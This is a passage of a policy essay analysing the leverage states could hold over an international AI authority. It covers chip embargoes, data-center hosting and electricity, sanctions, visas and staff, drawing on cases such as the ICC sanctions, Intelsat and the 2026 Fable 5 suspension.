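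Better designs would also keep improving chips during an equipment ban, though progress would slow because some of it depends on new machines. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, with more chips and better chips each contributing a factor of about 1.6. A ban would mainly limit the number of chips.

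Refusing repairs would probably hurt soonest. A fab's EUV machines depend on ASML for maintenance, and they are so complicated that output would probably start to fall within months without it, though this is a guess. There is better evidence for data centers. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience with its Vela and Blue Vela AI clusters, where 2 to 5 percent of hardware failed each month and often needed repair by the vendor. If the authority lost that share of its remaining machines every month and could repair none of them, it would have between 54 and 78 percent of its capacity left after a year.

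It would do better than that, because a broken cable or fan doesn't ruin a server's processors, and technicians can strip dead machines for parts. Spare parts are also cheaper to store than processors. Still, an authority that had prepared only for a halt in chip deliveries could be in trouble within a year because it lacked much simpler parts.

### How long do AI chips last?

Estimates of how long AI chips last range from one year to about ten, largely because they measure different things. The Compute Law Blog gives one or two years under heavy training, and three at most. According to Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*, the investor Michael Burry and others consider two or three years realistic. If these short estimates were right, a three-year embargo would leave the authority with very little computing power.

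The "three years at most" claim has a weak basis. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to an anonymous investor's Twitter post quoting an anonymous Google engineer. Goedecke instead relies on the record of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95 percent of its best-cooled GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) survived for three years. After six years, survival in the same part of the machine ranged from just over 60 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on how close a GPU was to the cold air. Titan's chips were older and used less power than today's, so its record may overstate how long current chips last. However, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, runs its GPUs intensively for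 five or six years, then uses them for several more years in less demanding work.

Companies often replace chips long before they fail because they can buy something better. When a data center's electricity supply is fixed, an old chip uses power that would earn more in a new one, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. This is why many data-center GPUs leave service after about three years (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026). By March 2026, second-hand V100s sold for $60, a fall of more than 99 percent, yet *DumpsterCluster* shows that chips at that price can still run a 70-billion-parameter language model.

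Under an embargo, the authority could not buy better chips, so it would keep its old ones until they broke or until their electricity cost more than their work was worth. The chips' physical lifetime therefore matters much more than their commercial lifetime when estimating the authority's reserve.

### Three years without deliveries

Suppose the authority has 100 units of compute when deliveries stop, and 9 percent of its chips fail each year. The failure rate comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. The Compute Law Blog reports that 148 GPU failures and 72 memory failures interrupted the training over 54 days. Those 220 failures equal 1.3 percent of the chips, or about 9 percent a year at the same rate.

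With no replacements, the authority would have 91 units after one year, 83 after two and 75 after three. These figures are probably too low, because the 9 percent counts failures that interrupted training, including some that technicians could have fixed. At Titan's survival rate, the authority would have about 95 units.

Losing a quarter of its chips would be a nuisance for the authority. A training run that took 90 days on the whole system would take about 119. The authority could avoid even this delay by storing spare units. If 100 units are always running and 9 fail each year, 27 spares are enough for three years. Large operators already need some surplus. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) projects from two and a half years of error records on Delta, an American system, that big AI systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cope with failures.

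Software would improve in the meantime, so the remaining chips would accomplish more. The size of this gain is hard to estimate, because results vary greatly from test to test and the most striking figures include causes other than better software. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another. But part of any fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware, since the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. Prices also fall when sellers accept lower profits. Neither would help an authority that can't buy chips.

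A better measure here is algorithmic efficiency, or how much a developer can achieve with the same amount of computation. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI, reports, citing Epoch AI, that this efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months. The next table applies both ends of that range to the shrinking stock of chips. Its lower rows show how many units the authority would have needed at the start, with the old software, to do the same work.

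| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 100 | 91 | 83 | 75 |
| Equivalent, if efficiency doubles every 12 months | 100 | 182 | 331 | 603 |
| Equivalent, if efficiency doubles every 6 months | 100 | 364 | 1,325 | 4,823 |

So after three years of embargo, the authority could do at least six times as much as on the day the embargo began, and perhaps 48 times as much. This assumes that software would keep improving at the usual rate, which is uncertain. Developers test new ideas by running experiments on chips, and the past rate comes from years when their supply of chips was growing. An authority with a fixed supply might make slower progress, though AI systems that do AI research could speed it up.

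### If rivals keep buying

The same embargo looks far worse for the authority if other developers still get chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they aren't statistically significant. The world's total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year covered by Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

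A rival that also started with 100 units and grew at that rate would have 260 after one year, compared with the authority's 91. After three years it would have 1,758 to the authority's 75, leaving the authority with about 4 percent of its rival's compute. Better software doesn't change the ratio if both sides have it. To keep up through software alone, the authority would have to make its software 2.9 times as efficient relative to its rival's every year. It would also have to keep its methods secret, which may not be possible for long. On Epoch AI's index of cyberattack skills, the best model with publicly available weights is only six or seven months behind the best closed ones.

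An authority that began with a lead in compute would have more time. If MacAskill's plan gave it three times the compute of its nearest rival, the lead would disappear after about a year of embargo. A tenfold lead would last a little over two years. In the cutoff formula, these periods would be the authority's reserves for staying ahead.

They might be shorter for some uses. Newer chips are especially good at running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow, but after one year at that rate, the rival would have 460 units of agent capacity and the authority would have 91.

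### If the treaty bars rivals

Now suppose that the treaty forbids anyone else to develop frontier AI, and that states enforce it. The authority still couldn't serve many more users or attempt much larger training runs, and if member states had come to rely on its services, they would feel the shortage too. But no rival would overtake it. With better software, its 75 units could remain the most capable AI in the world until the machines wore out, which might take six years or more, judging by Jean Zay. A state that withheld chips to win a concession within a year or two would therefore have little leverage.

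The authority would be less secure than this suggests, because companies might keep buying chips to run existing models, which a ban on frontier development wouldn't necessarily prevent. If world capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost 18 times as large after three years, while the authority's capacity would have shrunk by a quarter. If the ban then collapsed, the companies with the most chips could soon start training runs that the authority couldn't match.

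A member state's threat would be much stronger if it could both stop deliveries and allow a rival project to begin. The United States is in the best position to do this, since it has jurisdiction over the leading chip designers and several companies that already know how to train frontier models. The Netherlands could stop the supply of EUV machines, but it has no comparable AI developer to take the authority's place.

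## What power comes from hosting data centers and supplying electricity?

A host state can hurt the authority much sooner than a chip supplier can. It has several separate powers over a data center on its territory:

- Legal jurisdiction. It can give orders to whoever runs the site and punish those who disobey.
- Physical control. Its police or army can surround the site, enter it, remove the chips or copy the model weights.
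- Control of supplies. Electricity, fuel, water and network cables all cross its land, and it can cut them without going inside.

Unless the authority could build at sea or in orbit, every site would be in some state that could cut its network cables, cut off its electricity or seize it. Cutting the cables would stop a site from serving users but might let it go on training with data it already holds, whereas cutting the power would stop everything. Seizing the site could even leave the host better off, since it would gain working chips and perhaps a copy of the model.

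### What treaty immunities protect

States usually exempt international organizations from some of these powers. Under a 1946 convention, the United Nations' premises and archives are inviolable, so local officials may not enter the premises without its consent. Governments may not search or confiscate its property. The convention also exempts goods for the UN's official use from export bans. An AI authority would want the same exemption if it ever had to ship its chips out of a country.

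The UN's 1947 headquarters agreement with the United States requires American authorities to do what they can within their powers to keep the New York site supplied with electricity, water and other services. If service is interrupted, they must treat the UN's needs as equal in importance to those of essential US government agencies. A host might hesitate to offer an AI authority the same terms, because a large AI data center uses as much electricity as a city, far more than the UN's office buildings. In a shortage, the host would have to put the authority ahead of many homes.

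Immunities would be most useful against minor harassment, such as lawsuits, tax demands and searches. They can't physically stop a government that is determined to violate them. The US embassy in Tehran was inviolable under a treaty that Iran had ratified, but militants seized it in November 1979 and Iran's government supported them. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, but Iran held the last 52 until January 1981, when it released them under a negotiated deal.

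Cutting the power would be less dramatic than entering the premises, because the host would only have to instruct the electricity company, which has no immunity. The authority could complain that the host had broken the treaty, and other members would have legal grounds to retaliate, but the site would still have no power.

### What happens when the power goes off

The three largest AI data centers in November 2026 were all in the United States, according to Epoch AI: New Carlisle in Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts for computing; Colossus 2, with 946; and Stargate Abilene, with 824. These figures are estimates, and about one in five is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4. They also exclude cooling. Epoch AI normally adds about a fifth for sites run by companies like Amazon, which would bring New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 megawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be much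 larger, with 2,263 megawatts for computing by 2028.

If a host disconnected a site the size of New Carlisle, events would probably go like this:

1. Batteries take over at once. They typically last only minutes, which is long enough for backup generators to start.
2. The generators burn stored diesel. Data centers commonly keep a day or two of fuel, though a site built mainly for training may have less backup, because a training run can stop and resume. Diesel generators use about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so running the whole site would take some 7.5 million liters a day, or more than 200 tanker trucks. A host that had cut off the electricity would presumably stop the trucks too.
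3. The operators reduce the load. If they ran only a tenth of the site, two days of fuel would last nearly three weeks. They would probably stop training first, after saving the state of the run, and keep the most important services going.
4. The fuel runs out and the site shuts down. The chips are undamaged, but the authority can't use them until the host relents.
5. The authority moves what work it can to other sites.

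An authority moving its work out of a host country would find it easier to copy the model than to find free chips. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in under four minutes. A careful authority would already have copies elsewhere in case the host cut the cables first. But if the other sites are already full, moving work there displaces other work. A large training run is harder to move than a service for users because it needs many chips with fast connections between them.

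### Generating electricity on site

The authority could build its own power plants beside its data centers. American developers have begun to do this because a grid connection can take up to a decade. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports that by October 2026 developers had announced more than 115 gigawatts of gas plants at data centers, but only 4.9 gigawatts were operating and 15.8 were under construction. Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) reports that the operating capacity had nearly doubled since June.

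Gas generators are affordable by the industry's standards. Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of them for $3.4 billion, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). That capacity would be enough to power all of New Carlisle, and the price is less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 cost.

Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, describes the purchase as securing "power autonomy". This autonomy is only from the grid, because the data centers still need a supply of gas. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market launch has a section on "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints" (Marcellus Drilling News, *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines*, 2026). Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that the company warned investors about fuel prices and pipeline capacity.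 A host could cut off a gas-powered data center by closing the pipeline as easily as it could cut off a grid-connected one at the substation.

Storing gas would give the authority some time. By a rough calculation, one of the largest tanks used at gas terminals, holding 200,000 cubic meters of liquefied gas, would run a site like New Carlisle for about two and a half weeks. That is much longer than the two days covered by diesel, but far shorter than the roughly two years it takes to build another site.

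A host state can cut off a data center's gas supply, but not its wind or sunlight. *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* (Patel, 2026) describes a new Google site in the Texas Panhandle that will combine a data center with more than a gigawatt of wind, solar, storage and gas. If the host cut off the gas, an authority with a similar site could keep part of it running indefinitely, unless the host sent people in to shut it down.

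On-site plants can also break down. Latitude Media reports cracked turbines at xAI's Colossus campus and at smaller projects in the United Kingdom, partly because AI work makes power demand swing by megawatts within milliseconds. At a data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, the on-site gas plant failed in the summer of 2026, and the operator ran diesel generators for nearly 24 hours. Many developers have no crews to maintain such equipment and must call in outside experts. An authority in that position would depend on those experts and on the host to let them in.

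Power plants also need permits, and how much leverage this gives the host depends on whether it wants to enforce its rules. xAI has run dozens of gas turbines in Memphis since 2024, some of them without permits, and Newsroom America describes opponents' court challenges as ongoing. A government that wanted the data center to succeed might overlook a missing permit for years, then demand it during a dispute. Local objections could give it a pretext, and Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) identifies local backlash as one of the main threats to off-grid projects.

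### The obsolescing bargain

The oil companies in Keohane and Nye's example lost their advantage over host governments after they had invested. The economist Raymond Vernon gave the classic explanation, the "obsolescing bargain", in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). At first the company gets generous terms, partly because it could go elsewhere and partly to compensate it for the risk that the project will fail. Once the project has succeeded, that risk is gone and the original terms start to look too generous. By then the company can't take its investment away, and the host's own people have been learning the business. The host demands more, and the company usually has to agree.

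Oil is the obvious test of Vernon's theory. Foreign companies built up the industry in Iran, Iraq, Libya, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela under long concessions, and by 1980 each country's government had taken over most or all of it, which fits the theory well. But an earlier attempt by Iran went badly. In 1951 it nationalized the assets of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, including the huge refinery at Abadan. Western companies boycotted Iranian oil and got more from neighboring countries, and Iran's exports almost stopped. A coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister in 1953, and the next year a consortium of Western companies took over running the industry.

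The oil market is a better explanation than sunk investment for why Iran failed and the later governments succeeded, because the Abadan refinery was just as impossible to move as anything that governments seized in the 1970s. In 1951 the companies had plenty of oil elsewhere. By the early 1970s there was little spare production outside the Middle East, and the host governments had more trained engineers and more independent buyers. A host's power over the AI authority therefore depends on how much spare capacity the authority has in other countries, as well as on how much it has sunk into that one.

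The comparison with oil has limits. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares oil concessions with the "sovereign AI" services that technology companies now sell to governments. It notes that oil has to be produced where it is found, while companies present AI as something that can be "grown" in every country. The authority could therefore choose among many more hosts than an oil company could, and might get better terms at the start. The paper's main concern is that governments will become dependent on the companies that supply the technology. A host that seized a data center could become dependent in the same way, because it would still need software, repairs and eventually new chips from abroad.

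Chips also lose value much faster than oil fields do. As an invented example, suppose a site costs $30 billion, with $20 billion for chips that lose their value evenly over four years and $10 billion for buildings and power equipment that last twenty. A seizure after one year would cost the authority $24.5 billion in assets, while a seizure after four years would cost it $8 billion. By then the authority would have to decide whether to spend another $20 billion on chips for the site, which would give it a regular opportunity to leave that oil companies rarely had. The host would have to behave well to get the new chips.

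This weakens Vernon's argument as it applies to chips but doesn't refute it. Resale value is a poor measure of the loss if the authority can't buy replacements, since old chips can do useful work for years. The site's electricity supply may be harder to replace than the chips, because an authority that left might have to wait years for a grid connection somewhere else. I expect the host's advantage to shrink each time the chips need replacing, and to last longest where power is scarce.

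### Where a data center is and who runs it

Which governments can give a data center orders depends on who runs it as well as where it is. A state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own citizens and companies abroad. If an American company runs a data center in Germany, both governments can claim jurisdiction.

To find out how often this happens, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected data on 775 data center projects outside the United States. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, then checked the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. The projects they found are in 123 countries and are worth $360 billion in total, though some are only planned. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers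 used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. Richardson and colleagues combine this with an estimate that the United States has 54 percent of the world's computing capacity. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent gives the US government a possible claim to about 76 percent of the total.

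That number is very rough. China discloses little about its data centers, which probably makes the American share look too high, but more than a third of the investment has no known operator, and some of those operators may be American. How much control a legal claim gives the US government also depends on whether the company cooperates and how the host government responds. MacAskill's plan would put half of the authority's computing outside the United States, but if an American company ran all of it, the US government would have a legal claim to every site.

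About 12 percent of the projects in the data had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations, most often because of politics and regulation in the host country or shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips. In the Netherlands, where a quarter of projects had setbacks, environmental rules were a persistent cause. A host can therefore quietly limit the authority's growth by approving new data centers slowly.

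### The suspension of June 2026

A letter from the US government was enough to take two AI models offline in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected organizations. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Anthropic's other models remained available.

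The dispute was about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had reported. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the flaw grave and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

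Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, although the government's legal position was uncertain. Rozenshtein writes that Commerce most likely relied on its power to require a company, by letter and without the usual public consultation, to get an export license. Nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before, and it's unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to justify an order that covered all foreigners, which was odd, according to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review.

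The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejected harmless requests more often. It also promised the government early access to new models, prompt warnings about weaknesses and computing capacity for research. It is hard to tell how much of this was a concession, because Anthropic says some of the commitments reflect work it was already doing.

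The most important fact for the authority is that users all over the world lost access after the US government gave an order to a company under its jurisdiction, without having to touch a data center. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that allies at first got no exemption, and that the French president warned European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

The authority might be harder to coerce than Anthropic, a private American company without immunity. It could refuse to obey such a letter, and a court might be unable to enforce it. But Commerce could instead send the letter to the company that ran the authority's data centers. The United States would have a reason to settle quickly if its own economy relied on the authority's AI. It had a similar reason in Anthropic's case, because its order took the models away from Americans too, and Rozenshtein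 thought a long ban could weaken confidence in the country's AI industry.

### One large host or ten small ones

The authority could reduce any one host's power by spreading out its sites, and a founding treaty could require this to balance power among the members. Suppose the authority needs 100 units of computing capacity. In the first arrangement, a single host has 50 of them, and any spare capacity is outside that host. In the second, ten hosts have equal shares of both the 100 units and any spare capacity. The table shows how much the authority would lose if one host (the large one, in the first arrangement) shut down everything on its territory.

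| | One host has 50 units | Ten hosts have equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with no spare capacity | 50 units | 10 units |
| Loss with 20 spare units | 30 units | None |
| Spare units needed to avoid any loss | 50 | About 11 |

With 20 spare units on top of the 100 it needs, the authority would have 12 with each of the ten hosts. If one host shut its units down, the authority would have 108 left, which is still enough. A shutdown by two hosts would leave it with 96, and a shutdown by four would leave it with 72. The single large host could leave it with 70 by acting alone, so four governments would have to agree to do about as much damage.

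Spare capacity is expensive, but much less so when the sites are spread across more hosts. If every 10 units cost as much as Colossus 2, about $36 billion, the authority would have to spend about $180 billion to protect itself against losing the large host, but $40 billion to protect itself against losing any one of the ten. In the meantime, it could use the extra chips for experiments and other work that can wait.

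There are still good reasons to concentrate the sites. Large single sites make it easier to train more capable models, and the computing capacity of the largest has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ten sites with 10 units of computing capacity each can't necessarily do a training run that needs 50 units in one place. With more hosts, more governments could also enter a site and copy the weights, and only one would need to do so for the weights to leak.

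The calculation also assumes that a shutdown in one country leaves the other sites running. If the same American company ran all ten, the US government could order it to shut them all down at once, including the spare capacity. To get the full benefit of spreading its sites across countries, the authority would have to run them itself or hire operators from several countries.

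## What can a state do through the authority's staff, offices and contractors?

Governments have put pressure on international organizations by locking officials out of the banking system, refusing visas to people traveling to meetings, and withholding money. These methods don't require control of data centers, and the authority would be exposed to them because its employees would be citizens of states and it would need banks, software and offices. The best recent evidence is the American campaign against the International Criminal Court (ICC), which began with sanctions on one man in February 2025 and by October 2026 covered the whole institution.

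### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The United States and Israel are not among its 125 member states. Its founding treaty lets it prosecute even citizens of non-members for crimes committed on a member's territory, a power the United States rejects. Its judges allowed an investigation in Afghanistan that included alleged crimes by American troops, and in 2024 the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

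President Trump first sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, then added judges and deputy prosecutors. The court's president, Tomoko Akane, was added in August 2026, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2026). By September the list had 13 officials, including half of the court's 18 judges, according to The News International's *ICC ‘buffered’ itself against US sanctions, deputy prosecutor says* (2026).

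Any American person or company that provides these officials with money, goods or services risks a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, according to Justice Info's article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. The sanctions also affect officials' lives outside the United States. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the news agency AP that she immediately lost access to her credit cards. Amazon's Alexa stopped responding to her, and an e-book she had bought disappeared from her device. She can't buy dollars or some other currencies because the transaction would pass through the American financial system, she says in LRWC's *Attacks against the International Criminal Court*.

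Some organizations stopped dealing with the court, though the sanctions at that stage named only individuals. Belshaw's *The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor has lost access to his email* quotes an AP report that the leaders of one nongovernmental organization wouldn't reply to emails from court officials. In September 2026 the Russian technology site CNews reported in *Америка бьет по Европе* that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the court. A state can therefore deprive an organization of suppliers outside its direct authority, as long as those suppliers are afraid of the state.

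Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the sanctions on individuals slowed the prosecutor's office in the first few months but didn't stop its investigations. Prost said she and her colleagues were "absolutely undeterred", and three judges are suing the US government, as MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports.

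On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the court itself. Quell (2026), in *'Piece by piece'*, reports that the sanctions cut the court off from American financial services, technology companies and dollars, and give American firms six months to end their dealings with it. Eight US allies, including the Netherlands, Japan and the United Kingdom, objected in a joint statement. The European Union could go further by using its "blocking statute" to forbid European companies to comply with the sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called this the "nuclear option". In early November, Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, was still urging the European Commission to use the statute.

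The sanctions on the whole court take effect on April 7, 2027. The threat of a complete cutoff has led members to begin preparing to negotiate, although the Dutch government says it wants the sanctions reversed (Darroch, 2026, *Berendsen says Netherlands will fight US sanctions against ICC*). Before the members' annual meeting, diplomats expected no agreement on reforms that would satisfy the United States, but several said privately that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be "clarified" (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). On December 7 the members unanimously set terms for diplomatic contacts with the United States (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*), but they have made no known concession.

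### Who disconnected the prosecutor's email?

In May 2025 AP reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. People often cite the story as a warning about dependence on American technology, but it's still unclear who disconnected his account.

Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the ICC "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned ..." and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated that the services had never stopped, and the court declined to comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In February 2026 another Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told a British parliamentary committee that the court had made the decision. The company then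 apologized and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

AP's report and Microsoft's first statement could both be true. Microsoft may have closed Khan's account while continuing to serve the rest of the court, or the court may have closed it because Microsoft had warned of the legal consequences. Either way, Khan lost his email because of a US order that was addressed to neither the court nor Microsoft.

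Microsoft has since looked for a way to avoid such disputes. According to a German magazine cited by heise online, Microsoft's lawyers now consider the company only a platform provider, so customers must decide whether a sanctioned employee gets access. This position may protect Microsoft more than its customers.

### What the court has managed to replace

On October 31, 2025, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to openDesk, open-source software developed by a company the German government owns. By late September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites an interview with a deputy prosecutor. The court had found workarounds for banking and health insurance, and had paid its staff months in advance.

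In the cutoff formula, the court's replacement time for office software was about 11 months, and the salaries it paid in advance count as a reserve. Six months' notice would have been too short for the switch, but because the pressure was gradual, the court had time to prepare and started the switch a year before the United States sanctioned it as a whole.

The court may find it harder to replace the software it uses for other work. In 2022 it signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose software stores and analyzes evidence, and the next year the prosecutor's office began storing evidence with another American product. The court doesn't say which suppliers it still relies on. Thorne expected court-wide sanctions to "bring things to a halt", though he said so before the court finished changing its office software.

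He has also suggested, in Anderson (2026), *US sanctions*, that the US administration may see the court as an "institutional pilot". The United States has never joined the ICC, but it would probably be a member of an AI authority and have money invested in it. However, the authority would also use far more American technology than a court does, and no German ministry offers an alternative supply of AI chips.

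### Visas and unpaid dues

Host states can also control who reaches an organization's offices. The UN's 1947 headquarters agreement forbids American authorities to impede members' representatives, or people the UN has invited, on their way to its New York headquarters, whatever the relations between the governments concerned. But Congress asserted a right to protect national security when it approved the agreement, and the US and the UN have disagreed about visas ever since.

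In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), who wanted to address the UN General Assembly. It cited the PLO's links to terrorism. The UN's chief lawyer concluded that the refusal broke its headquarters agreement with the United States, and the Assembly voted 154 to 2 to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on December 13. A host's courts can sometimes protect an organization better than diplomacy can. Earlier that year the US government had tried to close the PLO's mission in New York, but a federal court stopped it, ruling that a new anti-terrorism law did not override the agreement.

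In August 2025 the United States denied or revoked the visas of Mahmoud Abbas, the Palestinian president, and about 80 other officials before the UN General Assembly's annual meeting. The Assembly still met in New York, but voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video, which he did in September. The ICC's members had planned to hold their 2026 meeting at UN headquarters, but moved it to The Hague because of US sanctions and visa restrictions (ICC Assembly of States Parties, *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties*, 2026).

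A host state that refused visas would disrupt the authority's research more than its board meetings, which could be held elsewhere or online just as easily. The research would be harder to move because staff who handle model weights might have to work inside guarded buildings without outside network connections, to protect the weights from theft. The stricter this security, the more power the host would gain from refusing visas to researchers.

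Withholding money works more slowly. The United States is supposed to pay 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, and in February 2026 it owed that budget about $2.19 billion, plus $2.4 billion for peacekeeping. The UN has responded by cutting spending and thousands of jobs. If a member with the same share stopped paying the authority, the others could cover the gap by raising their contributions by 28 percent, though this would be difficult. An authority that sold access to its AI would depend less on contributions.

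### Intelsat's American manager

Like the authority in MacAskill's plan, Intelsat at first relied on a company for its technical work. When its founding members signed interim agreements in 1964, only American companies had experience with commercial communications satellites. The members appointed COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier, to manage the whole system.

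COMSAT, which ran Intelsat's satellites, also represented the United States on the governing committee that supervised it. Votes on the committee depended on investment. COMSAT started with 61 percent of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.6 percent. It needed 12.5 percentage points of support from other members to pass important decisions, but nothing could pass without its support.

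European governments disliked this, partly because most of the contracts went to American manufacturers. They could push for change because the 1964 agreements were temporary and required the members to negotiate permanent ones. The United States wanted a single worldwide network, so it needed the others to stay. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capping any member's vote on the new board at 40 percent and putting a director general who answered to Intelsat in charge of management. COMSAT kept working as a contractor for another six years while Intelsat built up its own staff.

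The change took 15 years from the first agreements. That was tolerable for satellites, but if an AI authority depended on one company for that long, the most important decisions might be made before the dependence ended. The authority could shorten the transition by requiring the company to hand over its training code and data from the start, and by placing its own engineers in the company's teams. Hiring companies from several countries would also help, though the main candidates MacAskill names are all American-owned.

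The US government never ordered COMSAT to shut Intelsat down, so it's unclear how other members would have coped. An American AI company would probably obey such an order quickly, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. If the order covered foreign employees, as the Fable 5 order did, it could bar most of the authority's staff from using the models they were hired to improve.

### Whose employees are they?

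States can also put pressure on their own citizens at the authority. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments, and the authority's treaty would presumably do the same. Governments have nonetheless found several ways around such rules:

- **Screening.** In 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to. The UN had by then dismissed American employees who refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about communism. Its administrative tribunal awarded compensation to 11 of them, but the screening continued for decades. If the authority's work was secret, its staff would need security clearances, which their home governments could revoke.
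- **Bans.** In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips without a license. Within days, American equipment companies pulled staff out of Chinese plants, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.
- **Secondment.** Soviet employees of the UN were usually on loan from their government. One of them, Vladimir Yakimetz, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983, and the UN let his contract expire. An employee who needs his government's approval to keep his job has reason to follow its wishes.
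- **Arrest.** China detained Meng Hongwei, the president of the international police organization Interpol, when he visited the country in 2018. Interpol accepted his resignation, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for bribery.

A ban on citizens working for the authority would probably do the most damage at the beginning. So few people can contribute to frontier research that a country with many of them could cripple a new project by calling them home. Some would refuse, and others might change citizenship. But most would have families, homes and pensions to consider, and the sanctioned judges' experience suggests that a government can make life very unpleasant for people who defy it.

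Staff on loan also give their governments information. A member with a few loyal engineers inside the authority would learn early if the authority was stockpiling chips or looking for ways to do without the member's supplies. This is a small version of the panopticon effect, and it could make other forms of leverage more useful by giving states time to act.

### How much of this survives automation?

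AI reduces the number of people the authority needs, and so the harm a state can do by withdrawing staff. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they used its Claude models in 59 percent of their work on average. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. The models have improved greatly since then, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research.

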